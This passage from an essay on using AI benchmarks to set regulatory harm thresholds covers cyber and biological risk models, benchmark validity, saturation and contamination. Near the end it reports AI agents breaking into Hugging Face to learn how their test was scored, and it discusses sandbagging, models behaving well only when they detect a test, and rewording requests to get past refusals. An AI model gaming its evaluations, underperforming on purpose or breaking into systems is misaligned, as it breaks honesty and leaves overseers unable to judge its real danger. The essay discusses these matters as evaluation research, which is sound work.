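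Outcome benchmarks also give developers a reason to improve their safeguards. Better identity checks, for example, lower the expected harm but don't change the model's score on a simulated attack. Analysts can also choose to include benefits to defenders in an outcome benchmark, since a model that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who repair them. Anterola and colleagues set this benefit at zero in their cyber estimates, and they acknowledge that this makes the harm look larger.

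The two arguments mostly concern different decisions. Before release, a capability test is the better basis for deciding whether a model needs special treatment, because a developer can't lower the score by making optimistic assumptions about criminals. Once a model has crossed the capability threshold, someone has to decide who may use it and with what safeguards, which requires at least a rough estimate of harm. For frequent harms such as fraud, regulators could later compare the estimate with recorded losses and move the threshold if it was too high or too low.

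## Working back from the harm to indicators

Estimating harm means connecting test scores with attacks, losses or deaths. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, published a six-step method for doing this:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Build a risk model of each scenario.
3. Estimate the baseline, the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores.
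5. Ask experts how much the risk rises at each level of the indicators.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The aim is to be able to say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A capability test with such a statement attached would be close to an outcome benchmark, because each score would correspond to an amount of harm.

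### Scenarios and risk models

Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, its target and its method. The standard lists of each give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and prefer attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones. They think the bias is acceptable when looking one year ahead, because entirely new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk, but a legal threshold might have to last much longer.

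For each scenario, they use the familiar product of yearly attempts, probability of success and harm per success:

expected harm = N × P × h.

They split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, since AI could attract new criminals or help existing ones work faster. They also split P into the stages of an attack. If every stage has to succeed, the probabilities multiply:

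P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones. If an attacker can try several independent routes and any one of them is enough, the attacker fails only when all of them fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ), or 1 − Π(1 − p) for short.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to hold companies to ransom. They have an 80% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, then a 2% chance of getting past the company's backups. Each attempt's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.008. If each success costs $5 million, expected harm is $40 million a year. The table shows the effect of several possible changes, each made on its own.

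| Change | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | $40 million |
| Getting in becomes certain | 1.0% | $50 million |
| Getting in and spreading both become certain | 2.0% | $100 million |
| Chance of getting past the backups rises to 20% | 8.0% | $400 million |
| A second route past the backups opens, with a 10% chance | 4.7% | $236 million |
| Attempts triple | 0.8% | $120 million |

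An AI model that always got into the network would score perfectly on a test of that stage but would raise expected harm by only a quarter. Even a model that was perfect at the first two stages could not raise the chance of success above 2%, because the backups would still stop almost every attack. A much less impressive model that defeated the backups one time in five would multiply expected harm by ten. A regulator who wants a useful indicator should therefore find the stage that blocks the most attacks and look for a test of it.

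An analyst who overlooked the second route past the backups would underestimate the harm by a factor of almost six. Splitting an attack into more stages makes each stage easier to estimate and to match with a test, but it also creates more chances to leave out a route. Murray and colleagues add that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different stages, so that the product of their estimates corresponds to no attack that could really happen.

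### The baseline

The researchers estimate the baseline from police statistics, incident reports and data from security companies, and have an expert review each risk model. They tested one reviewer by changing three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, along with the stated reasons, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that he was reading critically, though a test of one person is weak evidence of how well other reviewers would do.

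A more basic weakness of the public data is that they omit many attacks. Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes, but criminals rarely publish their failures. Companies cannot report attacks they never noticed, and may keep quiet about others to protect their reputations. In a companion study that applies the method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that sources often gave widely different values for the same statistic.

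### Three tests for an indicator

The most direct evidence of uplift would come from an experiment in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. But such experiments are expensive, and their results go out of date when the next model appears. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new model. They choose benchmarks that pass three tests:

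- **Unsaturated.** The best models score well below the maximum. Once several models are close to full marks, the benchmark cannot tell them apart.
- **Validated.** Other researchers accept the benchmark as a meaningful measure.
- **Relevant to the risk.** The tasks resemble a step in the risk model, in the judgement of experts in the field.

They judge validation partly by how often researchers cite a benchmark. Anterola and colleagues use the same three tests but ask for independent replication, which is better evidence because a benchmark can become popular before anyone has checked it. Passing all three tests still does not show that a benchmark's scores rise and fall with real harm.

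For the companion study, researchers considered 24 cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rejected many of the others because the questions were multiple-choice or an AI model marked the answers.

Saturation can come quickly. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, they used a score of 55% on Cybench to represent the best AI. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark as saturated. Their verdicts on four candidates were:

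| Indicator | Unsaturated? | Validated? | Relevant to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | No | Yes | Partly; separate puzzles |
| BountyBench | Yes | Yes | Moderately; one stage of an attack |
| CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on real software flaws | Yes; best score about 20% | Partly; a single study | Highly |
| The 32-step simulated attack | Yes; best average 22 steps | Partly; no independent replication yet | Highly; many stages in sequence |

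They chose the 32-step attack as their main indicator. They rejected OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, because it used only some of the tasks and no outsider could check the result.

### From scores to harm

No existing data link a benchmark score to the number of companies that criminals will rob, so in the fifth step experts have to supply the link. The researchers give them about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts assume that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and that the attackers have full access to the model. The experts then estimate how likely the attackers would be to pass this stage, how many attackers there would be, and how much damage each success would cause.

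Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts can revise their answers after a group discussion; the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also let experts revise their answers. The researchers can interpolate between the five levels to get a curve that gives an estimate for any score. They can then use the curve to get an estimate for a new model from its score without consulting the experts again, at least until the benchmark saturates.

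In the final step, a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses. Using one expert per run preserves the links between that person's answers, since someone who expects AI to help a great deal at one stage may expect the same at others.

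Two simplifications probably make the estimates too low. In the simulation, the number of attackers does not rise with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average harm, so they tend to understate rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately. For laws such as SB 53, which concern single disasters, that model would matter more than the main one.

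### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The companion study modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts made estimates for only one, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make up to 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, with reasons and ranges, and then revise them. Because this can take a month of part-time work per scenario, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight. A human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

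In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised expected yearly losses above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped criminals research their victims and write convincing messages. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from a rise in the number of attackers, and in others from a higher chance of success or more damage per successful attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

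In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall may have nothing to do with AI.

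In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger. If the humans were right and the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the results there are much too low. But the humans' estimates may also be wrong. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently by overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty on one factor.

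The humans' estimates were also heavily skewed. Their average for total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of runs produced huge losses. A regulator who set a limit on expected harm would rely heavily on those extreme runs, which are the hardest to defend.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them to set priorities. A company can use the study to help decide which defences to strengthen first. Even the rankings call for caution, though, because the narrow ranges that distorted two scenarios could have affected others less visibly.

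A numerical forecast is easier to refute than a forecast of "significant" harm. If a risk model predicts that losses will grow tenfold and recorded losses stay flat, someone has to revise the model. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. The result would still be hard to interpret, because AI models and the methods of attackers and defenders will have changed in the meantime.

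### The $67.9 billion estimate

The nine scenarios assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues added release conditions to the same kind of calculation and applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts.

The baseline is $500 billion of harm from cybercrime worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for security spending. The estimate includes direct losses and the costs of response and defence, but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of losses in 2024 because it counted only what victims reported.

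Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what public access to the model would add to each. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year at the baseline. The model adds 20%, or 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The same calculation for all ten kinds gives:

| Type of attack | Added harm per year |
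|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled attacks on larger companies | $18.00 billion |
| The most advanced attacks, including those by states | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.90 billion |

The benchmark affects only the second row, where the researchers use the model's success rate on the simulated attack, six in ten attempts, as its chance of success. If the model had succeeded twice in ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did, the total would have been $55.9 billion, and if it had never succeeded, the total would still have been $49.9 billion. The main indicator therefore determines only about a quarter of the estimated harm. The researchers chose the low-skill figures themselves, and no benchmark adjusts them for different models.

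To account for release conditions, they multiply the added harm by an *exposure factor*. Public access has a factor of 1. The largest factor that would keep added harm below $1 billion a year is

1 ÷ 67.9 = 0.0147, or about 1.5%.

A developer would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm that public access would cause. The researchers' own estimates of added harm are:

| Release condition | Added harm per year |
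|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Vetting reduces the total so much because it excludes almost all low-skill criminals, who cause most of the harm in this calculation. The researchers assume that vetting leaves attackers at the bottom skill level with 0.1% of the exposure they would have under public access, but state-level attackers with 9%, since spies can pose as legitimate customers. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing vetting scheme meets it.

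### How far the estimate can be trusted

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge how much of this they chose themselves. They adjusted the ten baseline figures until they added up to $500 billion, so the dominance of low-skill attacks is an assumption. The exposure factors have no published source. They skipped the simulation step, so the $67.9 billion estimate of added harm has no uncertainty range. Changing only the baseline, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, raises the added harm from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion and lowers the permitted exposure from about 7% to 0.7%.

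For skilled attacks, they use the 60% success rate from the simulated network. When they instead multiply the values for each stage of such an attack from the SaferAI ransomware scenario, they get 8.4%. They call this sevenfold gap an open question. The lower rate would reduce the second row of the table from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Other choices make the total too low. The calculation applies the improved success rates only to the additional attempts, as if existing attackers would not use the model. If existing low-skill and skilled attackers also succeeded at those rates, the total would be about $164 billion. The researchers also note that an AI working alone could launch far more attacks than the 2% to 20% increases they assume.

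Leaving out the benefits to defenders raises the harm estimate, especially for low-skill attacks, where the researchers believe defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of it, about $18.25 billion would remain. They conclude that even then, public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm a year.

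The conclusion holds when one input changes at a time, but it could fail if several are wrong together. For example, if defence cancelled all the low-skill harm, skilled attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time, and the baseline were $100 billion, added harm would be about $0.55 billion, which is below the limit. This combination is probably too optimistic, but estimating how unlikely it is would require a simulation.

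The $1 billion limit is also a poor match for SB 53's single-incident rule, because Anterola and colleagues add up a year of attacks, most of which cost between $10,000 and $550,000. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

This difference could reverse the conclusion. In the calculation, only two kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average. Public access to the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or about one every 380 years. It also adds roughly one successful attack on a software supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. Some of these would cost more than $1 billion, but the calculation cannot show how many because it uses only averages. The risk of a legally defined catastrophe therefore remains unclear, even though the same inputs put yearly harm at 68 times the limit.

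Regulators could check the baseline against records of past attacks, since it implies about seven attacks a year that cost billions of dollars each. If investigators cannot find that many, the figures for the most serious attacks need revising.

The calculation is most useful for identifying what to measure next, such as how often impostors pass a vetting check. According to the paper, its proposed capability limit would stand even if the dollar figure changed.

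### Why biological risk has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and declined to produce a number. They could write down the formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but had no observations for any of its terms. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed a complete success, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

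The structure of the risk is also uncertain. The researchers divide an attack into six stages. AI helps most clearly with the stages that depend on information, while others depend on materials and practical laboratory skill. If every stage has to succeed, better information may change little, as with the company's backups in the earlier example. But at two stages an attacker could choose among several routes, so treating each of those stages as a single obstacle makes success look less likely than it is. Laboratory automation and biological design software may also weaken the practical barriers over time. The researchers regard these barriers as temporary protection and want someone to monitor them.

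They found no indicator that passed the tests and also covered the whole chain:

- Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning, so these questions no longer distinguish between them.
- On a test of practical virology problems, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. The test is not saturated, but it covers only one stage.
- Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people produce a full plan come closest to covering the whole chain. No other company runs them, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

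The results of the Anthropic trials are also hard to interpret. Scores were 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 1.97 times higher with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Its next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more serious errors. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model might also have detected the trial and given less help than it could. An earlier experiment, published in 2024 by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and those they wrote using only the internet.

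Researchers already have methods for asking experts about biological risk. Anterola and colleagues want a study that covers every stage separately, compares the results with a stated baseline, and uses a procedure that several companies accept. Existing studies meet some of these conditions, but none meets all three.

The limit is still only a tentative outline. It would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, the increase in an attacker's chance of success passed a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling. The increase would also have to come from the practical stages that currently block most attackers, because models already do well on the informational stages.

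A limit on the relative increase in the chance of a successful attack avoids estimating the number of attempts or casualties, but it cannot measure expected harm. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less danger than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance, yet both would count as the same increase. The limit would also miss some attacks that SB 53 covers, because the researchers designed it for casualties far above the statute's threshold of 50 people.

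## Where scores and harm come apart

A risk model based on test scores can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right, because the scores may not track the danger. For example, AI models do well on written questions about biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they help a person doing the laboratory work. Before attaching a legal duty to a score, a regulator should check the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

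### Checking what a test measures

The methods for checking whether a test measures what it claims to measure come from psychology. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply them to tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose a test claims to measure how much a model would help criminals break into companies. An evaluator could ask:

- whether the tasks cover every important stage of a break-in (*content validity*);
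- whether the conditions resemble a real company, with staff who might notice an intruder (*ecological validity*);
- whether models with higher scores go on to help with more successful break-ins (*predictive validity*);
- whether the scores agree with other hacking tests but not with tests of unrelated subjects (*convergent* and *discriminant validity*).

Predictive validity matters most for a threshold, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires a record of what happened after the test. Discriminant validity is easier to check. If models' scores on a history test predict their scores on a hacking test almost perfectly, the hacking test is probably measuring general ability.

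Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered disputed ideas, such as "harmlessness".

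The choice of questions can also mislead. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model may do well on them and still fail with larger numbers. A hacking test made up of puzzles from student competitions could have the same weakness.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found similar problems. In 81% of them, the researchers tested only predefined risks, so a model could pass and still cause harm in a way nobody had thought to test. Of the 36 benchmarks that graded severity, only 14 included a justification for the grades. In 68% of all the benchmarks, each test was a single exchange with the model, although a real user can ask again. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

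They also describe how a measure becomes less valid with each simplification. A researcher who wants to measure the danger of violence first writes a list of violent requests, then labels each answer as a refusal or not, then reports a percentage. Requests in the same category can differ greatly in danger. In one study they cite, "violent wrongdoing" covered both planning an operation and role-playing in a story. A model that refused every role-play request and helped with every planning request could get the same score as one that did the opposite.

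### From refusal rates to real requests

The earlier comparison of self-harm with hateful content used a partial correction that Yu and colleagues propose, which takes account of how often people make each kind of request:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The table adds two more categories for the same model, Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, and the prevalence figures come from the WildChat conversations.

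| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 requests |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

The last two rows differ from the main table in Yu and colleagues' paper because that table contains an error. It gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6% and a frequency of 0.0115, and sexual content a refusal rate of 84.8% and a frequency of 0.0012. With those refusal rates, the formula would give frequencies of about 0.0015 and 0.009. The paper's appendix instead lists refusal rates of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, which give frequencies of 0.0012 and 0.0115. The researchers apparently swapped the two categories' refusal rates and frequencies in the main table but left the prevalence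 figures in place. The main table therefore implies that the model gave violent answers about ten times as often as sexual ones, when the corrected figures show the reverse.

Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when someone adds the categories together. Over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus would give a harmful answer to about one request in 50, compared with one in 78 for Haiku, even though Opus refused more of all AIR-Bench requests (84.4% compared with 82.7%). Opus refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common of the four.

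The correction also has validity problems. Many of the sexual requests in WildChat may be milder than those in AIR-Bench. If so, a model would accept more of them, but each acceptance would do less harm. The formula also counts a sexual story and advice on self-harm equally, as one harmful answer each.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues estimate how much a chatbot company might have to pay for copyright violations. They imagine a service with 1,000 daily users who each make 10 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. They assume that 1% of requests are attempts to get around the safeguards, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of the successes lead to legal action, and that each case costs $31,591:

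3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year.

The researchers present this estimate as an illustration, but a check suggests that it is much too high. It implies 0.44 legal cases a year for every 1,000 users, so a service with 10 million users would face about 4,400. That is more than the 3,944 copyright cases that the researchers say are filed in American federal courts each year. The error probably comes mainly from the 0.2% figure, which is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices. Copyright owners send those notices after they find a violation, but most would never see a private conversation with a chatbot. Still, an outcome estimate like this is more useful to a regulator than a refusal rate, because it can be checked against the number of actual cases.

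Models with the same score can also differ in potential harm because more people use one than the other. In an illustrative test about American teenagers and suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%. The estimate depends on an AI evaluator that agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 answers, and nobody observed actual harm. Even so, anyone setting a threshold has to consider whether a popular model should meet a stricter standard than an equally flawed one that few people use.

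### A trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers studying biological risk have compared test scores with what people could do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

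| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group completed the core sequence at 0.79 times the other group's rate, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Anterola and colleagues suggested a doubling as one possible limit for biological risk, so even a trial of this size could not establish whether the models had crossed it.

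Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked in detail. Pooling evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures.

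The forecasts in the table matter for any method that relies on experts to convert scores into harm. Experts and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but 5.2% did, so their absolute numbers were clearly wrong. They also expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, and this estimate of the uplift might still be right, since the trial's results don't rule it out. Murray and colleagues' method multiplies the uplift by a baseline, so both must be accurate.

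Written tests of models from the same period gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

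The comparison between the two studies is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, and the share of questions someone answers correctly differs from the chance of finishing a laboratory procedure. But a regulator who had read only the written results would probably have expected far more help in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models gave participants useful instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

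A chatbot's score on medical exam questions can also be a poor guide to how well it helps real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of people who used chatbots for medical advice, found that models did better on exam questions than with real users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and that the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. Models also scored higher with users simulated by another model than with real people, and those results matched only weakly. A regulator therefore cannot assume that tests with simulated users will predict what people will do with a model.

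The biology trial should not reassure anyone about current models. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and companies have since released much more capable models. People may also learn to use models better. In the written study, models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping, so the novices were not getting all the help available. A model could therefore become more dangerous after its release even if its test score stayed the same.

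### How a good test wears out

A test that tracks harm when researchers publish it can stop doing so later. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this with a simple equation:

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity.

Noise makes scores vary around the right value, while bias shifts them consistently in one direction, for example when a model has seen the answers. As validity falls, noise matters more.

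In their model, a question is informative if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models and developers have not learned to predict it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 70 are too easy to separate the best models, 20 are about right and 10 are too hard for all of them. A year later the models have improved and score higher, but the 20 questions have become easy and only the 10 hardest are informative. If validity is proportional to the number of informative questions, it has halved, and the variance caused by noise has quadrupled.

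Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement benchmarks become steadily more expensive, because only a few specialists can write questions hard enough for the best models. They also expect private companies to spend too little on replacements, since everyone benefits from a good benchmark but its maker receives only part of the value. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that a legislature that writes a benchmark into law should also fund its replacement.

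Saturation is already common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the uncertainty in that gap to get R, and calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the leading models are too close to tell apart. If the best and fifth-best models score 50% and 20% on a 400-question benchmark, the index is about 0.01. If later models at those ranks score 93% and 89%, it rises to about 0.82, which the researchers class as high.

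That result depends heavily on how they measure uncertainty. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the study, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. With the full 400, the second index would be about 0.02 and the benchmark would count as having low saturation. When they used full counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order hardly changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

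Saturation matters less for some legal purposes than for others. If a duty begins at a score of 60%, a benchmark on which every new model scores 95% still shows that they have all passed the threshold. But it cannot show which is most dangerous, and a regulator could not use it for a second, higher threshold.

*Contamination* occurs when test questions or answers reach a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. It is hard to avoid once researchers publish a benchmark. During Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. A developer that gathers training text from across the web can easily collect the same pages by accident.

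Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks did not last noticeably longer than public ones, though only four of their 60 were private. A secret test can still saturate because models get better at the task. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. As a compromise, Esposito and Zhang recommend that an independent body publish its procedures but protect a regularly updated pool of questions. This would suit a legal threshold, because a company would know how officials would test its model without knowing the questions.

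Developers can also deliberately raise a score by spending more on computing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark. Such spending is legitimate if the regulator wants to know the most a model can do, but the score is misleading if ordinary users will never spend so much.

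Developers can manipulate safety scores. Many researchers use an AI model to judge whether each answer is safe. A developer with a copy of the judge could block every answer it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. The developer's model would be no better, and answers that the judge wrongly marks as safe would still reach users. Eriksson and colleagues report evidence that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

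The AI model itself may also aim at the score. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their main goal seemed to be learning how their test was scored. An official who saw only the final score would not know whether the agents had earned it by doing the task.

Eriksson and colleagues also describe how researchers made models deliberately underperform on selected tests, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*. A developer could do this to stay below a threshold, or a model that recognised a test might do it without being told to. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would also seem safer than it is.

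These failures can bias a score in either direction. Contamination usually makes a model look more capable, so it may cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities, while sandbagging hides the danger by making the model look less capable. Repeating the test reduces noise but does not remove either bias.

### The argument against benchmark-based regulation

Some researchers conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. The fullest argument comes from Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and has four premises:

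1. Most proposed AI rules require someone to assess a system before its release.
2. They assume that benchmark results can show whether the system will be safe in use.
3. A test result guarantees behaviour in other conditions only if we understand what causes the behaviour.
4. Nobody understands the causes of a modern AI model's behaviour well enough.

They conclude that rules based on benchmarks will approve unsafe systems.

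The argument for the third premise compares AI with cars. Engineers know how speed and construction affect a crash, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds. No similar theory shows that a model that refuses one dangerous request will refuse another.

To support the fourth premise, they gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, each in 20 forms that differed only in details such as capitalization and the wording of the introduction. Some models refused a request in one form and answered it in another. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between forms, and one model's varied by 20.

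The experiment shows that a single refusal is weak evidence. This matters most for misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each wording has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer. The experiment casts less doubt on average scores. A range of 5 points across 20 wordings is fairly small, and some of it would arise by chance. The models were small or medium-sized and anyone can download them, so the results may not apply to the most advanced systems.

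### Better validation

One reply is that researchers can measure this instability and include it in the test. Bean and colleagues recommend varying the wording of questions, choosing questions that represent the whole task, and testing separately for skills that might distort the result, such as following a strict answer format. Stanovsky and colleagues' own experiment shows that varying the wording is practical. A regulator could require the worst result across many wordings instead of the result from just one.

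This does not answer the deeper objection, since some wordings will always be untested. But the third premise sets a higher standard of certainty than regulators use elsewhere. The EPA sets limits on chemicals without fully understanding how each one causes illness, and uses uncertainty factors to allow for what it doesn't know. Yu and colleagues suggest similar safety margins for AI benchmarks.

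It is hard to know how large a margin to use because researchers have rarely measured both a model's scores and its effects on people, and in the biology and medical studies the scores predicted the effects poorly. Unlike a margin for chemicals, a margin for AI would also have to allow for models that recognise tests and behave differently in them, and no fixed multiple is sure to cover that difference.

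### Scoring the benchmarks

Regulators could also test the benchmarks themselves. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone, along with 196 precautions. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, starts by assuming that every failure will happen, then gives a benchmark points for precautions that make a failure less likely or less serious.

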